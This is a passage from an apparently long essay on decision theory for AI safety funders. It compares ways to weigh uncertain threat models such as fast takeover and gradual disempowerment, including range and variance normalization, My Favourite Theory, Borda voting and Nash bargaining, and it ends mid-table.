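|---|---|---|
| The value of the option on each moral view | 2 | 1 |
| The value of the final outcome | 2 | 2 |
| The value of the whole gamble, with facts and values both unknown | 1 | 1 |
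| The value of the gamble that remains once the facts are known | 1 | 2 |

The first method, which is standard in the literature, makes the person cautious about the facts but not about values, so the policy ranks above the research. The last method does the reverse and favours the research, while the other two rank the two options equally. Dietrich and Jabarian don't argue for one method, but they think the natural default is to be as cautious about both kinds of risk as one's moral views recommend. In this example, that means using the third method.

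They prove that all the methods always agree only if the person is certain that a gamble is worth exactly the average value of its possible outcomes. The scores for agendas A and B rest on this assumption, so it makes no difference there whether the person averages over threat models or moral views first. For a funder who would pay extra for a safe bet, the order may matter. If such a funder uses the standard method, a project loses points for the risk that it fails, but not for the risk that it protects something worthless.

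## Putting threat models on one scale by range or variance

Normalization makes it possible to add values that have no known common unit by rescaling each value function so that some statistic, such as the range or the variance, is equal for all of them. The credence-weighted sum then uses the rescaled values. Economists have discussed this method for comparing people's preferences, and philosophers for comparing moral theories that can't otherwise be compared. The same arithmetic works for threat models.

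The method needs a list of options and the value of each. In the two-agenda example, the list should include doing nothing.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Agenda A | 4 | 1 |
| Agenda B | 1 | 8 |
| Range | 4 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The simplest version gives every threat model the same range, meaning the gap between its best and worst options. Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories in 2000. Here an 8-point reduction in the chance of gradual disempowerment counts as much as a 4-point reduction in the chance of a fast takeover, so d is 0.5. B then scores 2.5 and A scores 2.25.

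Variance normalization uses all the options instead of only the extremes. Under fast takeover, the average option is worth 1.67 points. The squared distances from that average are 5.44 for A, 0.44 for B and 2.78 for doing nothing. Their mean, the variance, is 2.89, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.70. The same steps give a standard deviation of 3.56 for gradual disempowerment, so d is 1.70 / 3.56 = 0.48, and B wins by 2.41 to 2.24. Choosing an option this way is called variance voting.

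Neither calculation measures how bad the two catastrophes are, so people who disagree completely about deaths, freedom and the long-term future will get the same d if they accept the same table.

Including "do nothing" also makes a difference. With only A and B, the two options differ by 3 points under one threat model and 7 under the other. Any method of this kind rescales those gaps to be equal, so d is 3/7 and the two agendas tie. With two options, the choice depends only on whether the threat models favouring A or those favouring B have more total credence.

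### Equal say and the case against range

Sen and Sepielli both thought it arbitrary to equalize the range, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one, or between the average and the worst. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that we can judge the methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. The principle is meant to be neutral about which theory is correct. If someone is very confident in any given theory, the method should not usually recommend things that are terrible according to that theory.

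Range fails this test when the theories have different shapes. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all actions into permissible and forbidden, with little difference within each group. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose possible outcomes run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying, which the absolutist theory forbids. If the two ranges are set equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Her 1% credence is then enough to rule out lying, and even 0.000001% would be. This happens because nearly every choice she faces could span the absolutist theory's whole range, while almost none would span more than a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range.

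Equalizing variance reduces this imbalance, because a theory that puts most options at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so the method shrinks it more. It also treats mirror-image theories alike. Under one theory, most options might be fine and a few dreadful, while under another, most are poor and a few wonderful. Equalizing the gap between the best option and the average gives more weight to the first theory, and equalizing the gap between the average and the worst gives more weight to the second.

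Range is also hard to use with theories that have no best or worst option. Under total utilitarianism, adding happy people always makes the world better, so the range is infinite. MacAskill and colleagues point out in *Moral Uncertainty* that such a theory can still have a finite variance if extreme options make up a small enough share of the total.

### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also make equal say precise in two ways. One starts from a theory that is indifferent between all options, which can never affect a decision. The further a theory is from indifference, the more influence it has. To measure the distance, we can treat the values of the options as coordinates. The fast takeover column is the point (0, 4, 1), which is 2.94 from the nearest point of indifference, (1.67, 1.67, 1.67). The gradual disempowerment column is the point (0, 1, 8), which is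 6.16 from (3, 3, 3). Making the two distances equal sets d at 2.94 / 6.16 = 0.48. Equalizing variance gives the same d, because straight-line distance from indifference is always proportional to the standard deviation.

The same argument supports other methods if we don't measure distance in a straight line. If we use the largest change in any one coordinate, it supports equalizing the range. If we add up the changes in all the coordinates, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. Straight-line distance is the only measure in this family that treats all directions in the space alike, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think that settles the question.

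The other argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. If we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory, knowing nothing about how the rest is divided, the choice usually stays the same, but it can change when two options are almost tied. For any two options, the chance that the addition changes the choice between them is proportional to the gap between their values on that theory. Giving theories an equal chance of being decisive therefore means equalizing the average gap between two options, which is called mean absolute difference normalization.

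Being decisive also matters more when the gap in value between two options is larger. If we multiply the chance of being decisive by the size of the gap, each pair of options contributes the square of its gap, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. In the example, the squared gaps are 9, 16 and 1 under fast takeover, which total 26, and 49, 1 and 64 under gradual disempowerment, which total 114. The square root of 26/114 is again 0.48.

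The proof requires some assumptions about ignorance, including that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. This last assumption describes grantmaking poorly, since similar proposals often arrive together after a funder announces an interest in a subject.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, reports that no method was clearly better than the others in every way, and that range, apparently the crudest, has the best formal properties. Its author still finds it odd that the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, since that seems to invite extortion. He or she is most attracted to equalizing the gap between the best option and the average, because an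 agent's job is to do better than acting at random.

### How an unchosen agenda changes the result

Suppose someone proposes agenda C, which would do nothing about fast takeover but take 20 points off the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe. With C on the list, the standard deviations are 1.64 and 7.98, and d falls to 0.21. A now scores 2.10, C scores 2.05 and B scores 1.32, so the funder should choose A, although B was the better choice before C was on the list.

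With d held at 0.48, C would have scored 4.8 and won easily, and B would still have beaten A. Under variance voting, adding C reduces the value of every point taken off the chance of gradual disempowerment, because the spread of the options has to stay the same when the best one removes 20 points instead of 8. As a result, the funder learns that much more can be done about gradual disempowerment and switches to working on fast takeover. If C then turned out to be illegal, the funder would have to switch back to B.

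The other methods are just as sensitive to the list.

| What the method equalizes | d without C | Choice | d with C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | B | 0.20 | A |
| Variance | 0.48 | B | 0.21 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 0.50 | B | 0.19 | A |
| Average distance from the median option | 0.50 | B | 0.19 | A |
| Gap between the best option and the average | 0.47 | B | 0.22 | C |
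| Gap between the average and the worst option | 0.56 | B | 0.17 | A |

This violates what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option should never make a previously rejected option the winner. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) reports the same problem in simple AI agents trained to choose by variance voting, and notes that it is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a voting system that doesn't use chance can meet this requirement and also respect unanimous preferences only if a single voter always gets their way. Arrow's result doesn't apply to a sum with a fixed exchange rate, because the sum uses information about the size of the stakes that a voting system doesn't have.

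Variance also depends on how finely we divide the options. If a funder lists two nearly identical versions of agenda B, d falls to 0.40, which hurts B, and A wins by 2.20 to 2.09. Range isn't affected, because a duplicate doesn't change the best or worst option. MacAskill and colleagues answer that each option should have a size, or measure, which its parts should share. If the two versions of B count for a sixth each instead of a quarter, d returns to 0.48. But safety agendas have no natural size, so someone still has to decide how large B is compared with A. A funder who thinks that B covers half of all the options will get 0.40 again.

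MacAskill and colleagues aren't worried that anyone could exploit variance voting, since moral theories aren't agents who could misreport their values. But people draw up the lists of proposals, so a supporter of agenda A could help A by suggesting a spectacular project against gradual disempowerment that narrowly loses, or by encouraging B's supporters to submit several versions of their plan.

### Normalizing over every decision

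As a remedy, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose fixing the scale once, using all the decisions a person might face. They call this broad normalization, as opposed to narrow normalization, which sets a new scale for each list of options. Broad normalization averages the variance over all the lists, weighted by how likely the person is to face each one.

Suppose a funder is equally likely to face the list with C and the list without it. The average variances are 2.79 under fast takeover and 38.2 under gradual disempowerment, so d is 0.27 in both decisions. The funder should choose C if it is available and A otherwise. These choices are consistent because A ranks above B in both cases.

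Broad normalization also avoids cycles. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks three options in the order Z, Y, X, 0.3 in one with the order X, Z, Y, and 0.3 in one with the order Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, any narrow method picks the one preferred by the theories with more total credence. Narrow methods therefore produce a cycle in which the person should choose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

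A better reason for the broad version is that it allows some decisions to matter more than others under the same theory. Whether to tell a particular lie may matter enormously to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian. Narrow normalization gives both theories the same spread in every decision, including this one.

However, hardly anyone could carry out the calculation. In the example, A is better than B if the funder had more than about a 6% chance of facing the list with C, and worse if the chance was lower. A real funder would need such probabilities for every list of proposals that could arrive. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities that person would start from before any evidence. If the funder's current probabilities were used instead, the scale would shift whenever the funder learned something. But with fundamental priors, two funders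 with the same evidence, values and credences could get different exchange rates because their priors differ.

They accept that this is difficult to use, since they are trying to say what makes a choice correct, not how to find it. In their book with Krister Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord instead tentatively prefer narrow normalization, partly because people can at least roughly apply it. They also doubt that choosing in cycles across separate decisions does a person real harm.

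Sepielli suggested using every conceivable option instead of the lists a person is likely to face. If we use range and a single measure of success, the worst conceivable action makes catastrophe certain and the best rules it out, so the range is 100 points under both threat models and d is 1. This is the same as counting percentage points of existential catastrophe, so B wins. Range can therefore give an exchange rate of 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on which options we include.

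The method has a smaller problem when we apply it to complete plans, which say what to do in each situation that might arise. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that variance then depends on details everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose a funder is equally likely to face the original three options or a second decision that matters only under fast takeover, where its variance equals that of the first decision. Over complete plans, d is 0.68. If the proposal in the second decision could arrive in blue or black ink, a plan can specify a different response to each colour, and d drops to 0.58. Broad normalization as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it avoids this problem, because splitting a decision into two identical cases leaves the average variance the same.

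One reader of the post suggested scaling the theories so that an extra dollar is equally valuable on each. If A and B cost the same, the best use of the money removes 4 points under fast takeover or 8 under gradual disempowerment, so d is 0.5. The reader later noticed that this method can create a feedback loop. When a theory's projects receive less money, the first dollar spent on them becomes more valuable, so the method scales the theory down and its projects receive even less. The reader gave up the idea as a way to handle moral uncertainty.

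### When the stakes are already known

Suppose someone has good reason to think that a gradual loss of influence would be brief and mild, doing only 1% as much harm as a fast takeover. Then d is 0.01, A is worth 2.005 and B is worth 0.54. Variance voting still picks B from the original three options, because multiplying every value in the second column by 0.01 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.01, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The person's knowledge of the relative harm therefore doesn't affect the result, however good the evidence for it is.

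The same thing happens when threat models differ in how much anyone can do about them. Suppose the two catastrophes are equally bad, but work on gradual disempowerment turns out to be a hundred times less effective than we thought, so that A removes 0.01 points and B removes 0.08. Adding up the points gives A the same large lead, 2.005 to 0.54. The method instead sets d at 48, as though gradual disempowerment had become far worse, and again ranks B first. A threat model under which nothing helps has no influence, because all the options are equal and there is nothing to rescale, but if one agenda helps even slightly, that threat model gets its full share of influence.

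Whether this is a mistake depends on what normalization is for. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe three purposes it might serve:

- to discover how theories really compare
- to limit the influence of high-stakes theories, even if we know how they compare
- to put theories on one scale when there is no fact about how they compare

They don't choose between these, and they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The first purpose doesn't work for threat models. It would mean that gradual disempowerment is half as bad as a fast takeover because the best available agenda against it removes twice as many points.

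The third purpose doesn't apply either if the person has one value function. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal say only for theories that can't be compared. They agree with Sepielli that a theory can't be treated unfairly in the way a person can, so if the stakes are low under a theory, we should represent them as low. This argument is even stronger for factual hypotheses. A homeowner may be unsure whether the house has faulty wiring or a loose window pane, but knows that a fire would cost perhaps a thousand times as much as a broken window. It would be strange to treat the two losses as equal in order to give both hypotheses equal say.

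Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the presence of a shared scale is perhaps the most important difference between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality. Anyone whose value function covers the outcomes of different threat models has such a scale for comparing them.

A funder who thinks d lies somewhere between 0.1 and 2 could use variance to choose a value, which gives 0.48. This value is not an estimate of d, and it contains no information about which part of the range is more likely.

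### Fanaticism

The second purpose, limiting the influence of high-stakes theories, could apply to threat models even when d is known. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical if it can require us to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate our choices. In one of his examples, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which option X is worth 10 and option Y is worth 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a theory on which X is worth 5 and Y is worth a million. The expected value of X is about 10 and that of Y is about 15, so by that measure the person should choose Y despite being almost certain that X is better.

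Threat models can dominate in the same way. If gradual disempowerment led to so much suffering that d was 1,000, B would be the better agenda for anyone with a credence above about 0.04% in that threat model. Under variance voting, the credence would have to be above about 47% for B to be better.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a case with even higher stakes. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has a 0.0001% credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life is worth the same on both theories, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. They call this conclusion perverse. Infinite stakes can leave an option with no defined expected value. This happens when someone gives some credence to a theory on which the option is infinitely good and some to one on which it is infinitely bad.

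Baker accepts that normalization prevents this but thinks its drawbacks are too great. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion which teaches that people should take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put much more time and money into helping others than into bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence. Broad normalization doesn't help much, because it allows a theory's stakes to be higher in some decisions than in others but not to be low in all of them. It therefore scales Dudeism up until its average stakes match those of Singer's view.

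The same objection applies to threat models, as the case with d at 0.01 shows. In that case, a threat model with half the credence and most of the harm rightly decided the outcome of the original sum, which was not fanatical. Giving threat models equal say means treating an ordinary difference in stakes the same way as an absurd one.

Shrinking only the extreme values can produce rankings that seem wrong. Baker considers a function that barely changes small values but levels off towards a maximum of 100. In his example with X and Y, it reduces the million to 100, and X wins by about 10 to 5. But suppose X is worth 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49, Y is worth 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51, and each is worth nothing on the other theory. X seems clearly better, yet the function reduces both values to 100, so Y wins. A higher maximum would fix this case but not similar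 ones with larger numbers. Anyone who takes uncertainty seriously should also have some doubt about whether limiting extreme values is right. If they weight that doubt by what is at stake, the huge values will influence the decision again.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines fanaticism mathematically and proposes two rules that avoid it. One chooses the option with the highest median value across theories, and the other drops the most extreme values before averaging. Both rules have to compare values from different theories to find the median or the extremes, so someone without a common scale can't use them to get one.

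Baker argues that we can't ignore high-stakes moral theories by claiming to know that they are false. A theory's higher-stakes counterparts give the same verdicts as the theory itself, so any example that counts against them also counts against the theory. Threat models are easier to rule out. "Gradual disempowerment leads to astronomical suffering" is a prediction about how institutions and AI systems will behave, and evidence can lower its probability. Some predictions will still be improbable but have enormous stakes. MacAskill and colleagues think that whatever solves this problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for morality as well. Baker examines several candidates and doubts that any of them does.

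### Normalizing moral views instead of threat models

Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill's suggestion to first add up the theories that can be compared, then vote only between the groups that remain. For someone choosing a safety agenda, this means averaging over the threat models within each moral view, where d has a meaning, and then normalizing the moral views if nothing connects them.

In the earlier example, A is worth 2.1 and B 1.3 on the welfare view, against 2.3 and 2.9 on the control view. With "do nothing" at 0 on both, the standard deviations are 0.87 and 1.25. Dividing each view's values by its standard deviation and giving the views equal credence yields totals of 2.13 for A and 1.91 for B. B has the higher total only if the credence in the control view is above about 66%. Unlike normalizing the threat models, normalizing the views preserves how the two catastrophes compare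 on each view. If d were 0.01 on both views, A would have the higher total at any credence.

Normalization is still the wrong method for this pair of views. It makes a fast takeover only 0.69 times as bad on the control view as on the welfare view, whereas holding the value of wellbeing fixed made it twice as bad and favoured B. When two views share a good, as these share wellbeing, that good is better evidence about the stakes than the spread of the options on a funder's list.

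Adding up the comparable theories first can also go wrong, as MacAskill and colleagues show. Suppose a person has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that ranks X above Y and Y above Z, 2/9 in a second theory that values X, Y and Z at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third, comparable with the second, that values them at 0, 10 and 20. Together, the second and third theories slightly favour Z. That slight preference gets their combined weight of 5/9, so Z wins. If the person gave up the second theory and divided its credence proportionally between the others, the first theory would have 4/7 and X would win. So X loses because the person has some credence in a theory that favours X. Variance voting gives the same results if the first theory spaces the options evenly.

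Normalization fits best where two moral views share no good that could serve as a unit, such as the welfare view and an absolute duty never to hand political authority to machines. It also suits a funder whose advisers report scores in units that nobody can translate, if the advisers have scored the same list. In both cases normalization erases no known differences in stakes, and giving each view or adviser equal say is a reasonable compromise. The funder should fix the list of options before seeing the scores, and check whether adding or removing a few plausible proposals changes the winner. If it does, the choice depends more on the list than on the advisers' views.

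A funder could also try more than one method. Davis (2025), in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, argues that confident rankings of very different causes usually depend on a particular way of handling uncertainty about values, and that the evidence for any one way is weak. Range and variance agree in every comparison of A and B above except the one where the funder lists B twice. This agreement only weakly supports their results, because both methods take their scale from the same list.

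## Choosing an agenda when the exchange rate is unknown or does not exist

Someone with no exact value for d can still choose between agendas if they know whether d is above or below the break-even value. If their credence in fast takeover is p, agenda A is better when d is below 3p / (7(1 − p)), which rises quickly with p.

| Credence in fast takeover | B is better if d is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
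| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 |

Someone who is sure only that gradual disempowerment is no worse than a fast takeover (d is at most 1) should choose A at any credence above 0.7. If they are also sure that d is at least 0.2, they should choose B at any credence below about 0.32. The exact value of d affects their choice only if their credence is between about 0.32 and 0.7.

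If we know only the limits on an exchange rate, we have a kind of partial comparability. MacAskill and colleagues think the right decision rule depends on which comparisons a person can make. By analogy, one might maximize expected value when the probabilities are known, but consider only the worst outcomes when the probabilities are completely unknown. A range for d supports a similarly cautious rule of dropping any agenda that does worse than some alternative at every value in the range.

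This rule can be useful even if the range is unlimited. Suppose a third agenda takes 2 points off the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe and 3 off the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the same budget equally between A and B takes 2.5 points off the first and 4.5 off the second. Because the split reduces both risks more, the funder can reject the third agenda without knowing d or having any view about which threat model is true.

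### When the range includes the break-even value

If we give each threat model a credence of 0.5 and d lies between 0.2 and 0.8, A is better by 0.8 when d is 0.2, and B is better by 1.3 when d is 0.8. One common rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the gap in value between the agenda we chose and the best one. Under this rule we would choose B, because its largest regret is 0.8, compared with 1.3 for A.

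But those figures use the loss from a fast takeover as the unit. If the loss from gradual disempowerment is the unit instead, A leads by 4 at one end of the range and B leads by 1.6 at the other, so the same rule favours A. The result of taking the middle of the range also depends on the unit, as it did when averaging an uncertain d.

A better response is to look for an option that does well across the range. The first projects a funder supports are often the best ones, so half the money might buy 70% of an agenda's effect. Splitting the budget equally between A and B would then take off 3.5 and 6.3 points, for a score of 1.75 + 3.15d. That is better than A if d is above 0.09 and better than B if d is below 1.47, so the funder doesn't need to know where d lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This depends on diminishing returns, because if half the money bought exactly half the effect, the score would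 always be halfway between those of A and B.

A funder can also use the size of the leads to decide how much effort to put into estimating d. A funder who would otherwise choose B can gain at most 0.8 points by learning the true value of d. If d were known to lie between 0.40 and 0.45, neither agenda could lead by more than 0.1, and the funder could reasonably choose either one at random.

### Acting on the most probable threat model

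Someone who thinks there is no exchange rate could stop adding up value across threat models and back whatever works best under the most probable one. The corresponding rule for moral theories is My Favourite Theory, on which people should follow the theory they have most credence in. Edward Gracely defended it in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

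The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an action that would slightly benefit a human but massively harm animals of some species. A person with 49% credence that these animals matter morally would be reckless to ignore that possibility, but they should still go ahead under the rule.

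Defenders of the rule reply that the objection assumes we can compare amounts of value between two moral theories, which they deny. If they are right that such comparisons make no sense, nobody can say that more is at stake on the view that the animals matter, or that the rule neglects the higher stakes.

This defence doesn't help someone with one value function who is choosing between threat models, because that person can compare the stakes, at least roughly. Christian Tarsney's version of the rule first combines the theories that a person can compare into groups, then follows the group with the most credence. Threat models that share a value function all fall into one group, so his version gives the same answer as the credence-weighted sum. It would pick a favourite only among moral views that can't be compared with each other.

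### How the answer depends on dividing scenarios

My Favourite Theory also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. With credences of 0.55 in fast takeover and 0.45 in gradual disempowerment, a funder who acts on the most probable threat model chooses A. If the funder splits fast takeover into takeover by a single system (0.30) and takeover by many cooperating systems (0.25), gradual disempowerment becomes the most probable threat model. The funder then chooses B, even though no forecast or value has changed. The credence-weighted sum stays the same, because 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 0.55 × 4.

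Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as the same if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. Under this principle, a funder would have to separate the two kinds of takeover, because the two would eventually call for different projects. The principle gives a definite answer, but that answer is B even when both kinds of takeover favour A.

MacAskill raised a similar case against this rule. Someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but doesn't know how much more. They split their credence among many versions, each less probable than utilitarianism. Under the rule, they must follow utilitarianism even when every version of prioritarianism recommends something else. The theory the rule selects could have less than 1% of a person's credence.

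Gustafsson answers that the objection relies on one of two ideas. One is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, in which case there is a better way to divide theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The other is that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, the rule called My Favourite Option. Following that rule can lead us to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight given to the worse off, may be deserved. This last point is weak for threat models, because describing a takeover in more detail makes each version less probable but is no evidence against takeover in general.

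My Favourite Option selects A if A is best against both kinds of takeover, because A then has a 0.55 chance of being the best option. But the result depends on how finely we divide the options. If agenda A comes in two versions, each best against one kind of takeover, their chances of being best are 0.30 and 0.25, and the rule again selects B, which has a 0.45 chance.

### Choices that are worse on every view

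Gustafsson stopped defending My Favourite Theory because he found that it can lead someone to a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory they take seriously. His example, adapted to safety funding, goes as follows.

A funder has a credence of 0.5 in each of two views, the welfare view and the control view. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but the funder hasn't read it and thinks it equally likely to support either. Reading it will raise the funder's credence in the supported view to 0.6. The funder will then choose between a joint project and a specialist project, and which specialist project is on offer depends on which view the paper supports. Each column of the table uses its own view's unit.

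| Paper supports | Project | Value on the welfare view | Value on the control view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | Specialist | 5 | 1 |
| | Joint | 4 | 4 |
| Control view | Specialist | 1 | 5 |
| | Joint | 4 | 4 |

1. If the paper supports the welfare view, that view becomes the favourite and the funder chooses the specialist project, because 5 is more than 4. If it supports the control view, the funder chooses the specialist project for the same reason.
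2. The paper is more likely to support the welfare view if that view is true. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6.
3. So if the welfare view is true, the plan of always choosing the specialist project has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.
4. The numbers are symmetrical, so the plan is also worth 3.4 if the control view is true.
5. The plan of always choosing the joint project is worth 4 on either view.

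The funder therefore knows before reading the paper that My Favourite Theory will lead to the worse plan whichever view is true. This argument doesn't require comparing the two views, since each expected value uses only one column. If the new credence is 1/2 + ε, the specialist plan is worth 3 + 4ε, so it is the worse plan whenever the funder is less than 75% confident after reading the paper.

The same thing can happen to someone who always acts on the most probable threat model. The example also works if the columns are fast takeover and gradual disempowerment and the funder is waiting for new evidence about how AI systems behave, which arrives often but rarely settles much.

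Other rules that avoid comparisons also choose the specialist project both times. Under the Borda rule, an option's score on each view is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. With two projects, the better one gets 1 and the worse one gets −1. Weighted by the credence in each view, the specialist project scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 whichever view the paper supports, and the joint project scores −0.2. Normalizing by range or variance makes the gap between the two projects equal on both views, so the funder again chooses the specialist project, which is better on the more credible view.

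Gustafsson thinks this is unavoidable. Without comparisons between views, we can say only that the views disagree about each decision and that one is slightly more credible. A conscientious person seems to have no option but to follow the more credible one, and doing that in both decisions produces the worse plan.

### Possible replies to Gustafsson

There seems to be no published reply to Gustafsson's argument, but he considers several possible replies himself. One is that the options in the example depend on what the paper says, which is unusual. He therefore gives a longer version in which a separate chance event decides the options. In that version, if the new credence is 0.6, the rules that avoid comparisons lead to a plan worth 5.3 on each view, even though another plan is worth 6.

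The 0.6 in the second step is also open to question, since the funder thought the paper equally likely to support either view. In this example, using 0.5 would make the specialist plan look worse, at 3 instead of 3.4. Gustafsson rejects 0.5 because maximizing expected moral value would sometimes fail a test based on it, even if the theories could be compared perfectly.

A funder could avoid the bad plan by committing at the start to the joint project and refusing to reconsider. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that it requires ignoring new moral evidence, and that a decision made at one moment should not have authority over all later ones. Foundations do bind themselves with multi-year budgets, often for good reasons, but they don't usually do so in order to ignore new arguments.

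Broad normalization also gives the right answer here. The two views have the same average variance across both decisions, so their units count equally and the joint project ranks first each time. But Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on options that are no longer available, or on the probabilities the person had before seeing any evidence.

A fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose one unit on the control view is worth k units on the welfare view. If the paper supports the welfare view, the specialist project is better only when k is below 0.5. If the paper supports the control view, the project is better only when k is above 2, so no value of k makes it the better choice in both cases.

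Changing the rate between decisions can be just as harmful with threat models. A funder with equal credences who uses a d of 0.3 one year would give up 3 points of reduction in the risk of gradual disempowerment to gain 1 point against fast takeover. If the funder uses a d of 0.8 the next year, they would give that point back for 2 points against gradual disempowerment. Together, the two trades lose 1 point against gradual disempowerment and gain nothing, which is a loss at any positive d.

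So a missing scale is a poor reason to act only on the most probable threat model. A funder who can't justify any particular d would do better to choose a plausible value, write it down and use it for every decision until there is a reason to revise it. The choice will still be partly arbitrary. Gustafsson accepts this and thinks maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach available. The only alternative he mentions is that it may be irrational to be morally uncertain at all, and he admits that this doesn't tell an uncertain person which theory to believe.

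Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, deny that a person's moral uncertainty affects what they ought to do. On their view, people should act on the true moral principles, given what they believe about the facts. This removes the need to compare moral theories, but gives no usable advice to a funder who can't identify the true principles. It also doesn't help with uncertainty between threat models, because that uncertainty is about facts.

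### Carr's proposal

Jennifer Rose Carr argued in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020) that we can maximize expected value without comparing theories. As Aboodi explains the proposal, people should divide their credence between hypotheses about how valuable the available options are, instead of between moral theories.

For example, a funder might have a credence of 0.5 that A is better than B by 1 unit, 0.3 that B is better by 1 unit, and 0.2 that B is better by 4 units. B's expected lead is then −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the funder should choose B. The funder can calculate this without referring to the welfare view, the control view or any other theory.

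But the three hypotheses must use the same unit. Aboodi agrees with Carr that the problem disappears once they do, and asks how a person could be justified in reaching such credences. Hypotheses from different advisers may not share a unit, but a funder who built all three from their own conflicting intuitions could use one unit throughout, as Inti did with her two assumptions about animal suffering.

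Aboodi points out that Inti's comparison would have been just as justified if she had called her two assumptions theories. He therefore suspects that Carr's proposal works only where people can also justify comparing theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carr's proposal among the approaches that assume a universal scale of moral value. Either way, the funder still makes the comparison, but now does so when forming credences.

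Many funders have a sense of how much better one project is than another but couldn't name a moral theory that explains it. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces the problem of comparing theories to how people assign values to options. He discusses asking how much a person desires an option on the supposition that a given theory is true. Since all these desires would belong to one person, they may be easier to compare than numbers from separate theories.

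### Voting by rank

When advisers can say which agendas they prefer but not by how much, a funder can use the Borda rule with their credences as votes. This avoids comparing the sizes of differences, either between views or within a view. If the options are A, B and "do nothing", and the credence in fast takeover is 0.55, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.9.

However, the result depends on which options are listed. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of B, then B beats three options instead of two under gradual disempowerment, and the copy also comes between B and "do nothing" under fast takeover. B now wins 1.9 to 1.2. Under variance voting, a copy of B made B less likely to win, so a supporter of B who wanted to influence the result would first need to know which method the funder was using.

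Ranking also discards information about how large the differences between options are. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider voting by rank inappropriate for theories that specify these differences. A funder who knows that B removes eight times as many points as A under gradual disempowerment has no reason to treat that as a narrow win.

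### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the size of differences within each theory without comparing them across theories. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool from economics. For each option, we take its gain over some fallback on each theory, raise that gain to the power of our credence in the theory, and multiply the results. We then choose the option with the highest product.

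Multiplying all of one theory's values by 10 multiplies every product by the same amount, so the choice doesn't depend on the unit. Splitting a theory with a credence of 0.55 into identical copies with credences of 0.30 and 0.25 doesn't change the products, because the exponents add up to 0.55.

The fallback does matter. In a real negotiation, it is what happens if the parties fail to agree, but moral theories don't negotiate, so someone has to choose it. The table applies the method to agendas A and B with credences of 0.5, assuming the funder can divide the money and half the money buys half the effect.

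| Fallback | Share of the budget for B |
|---|---|
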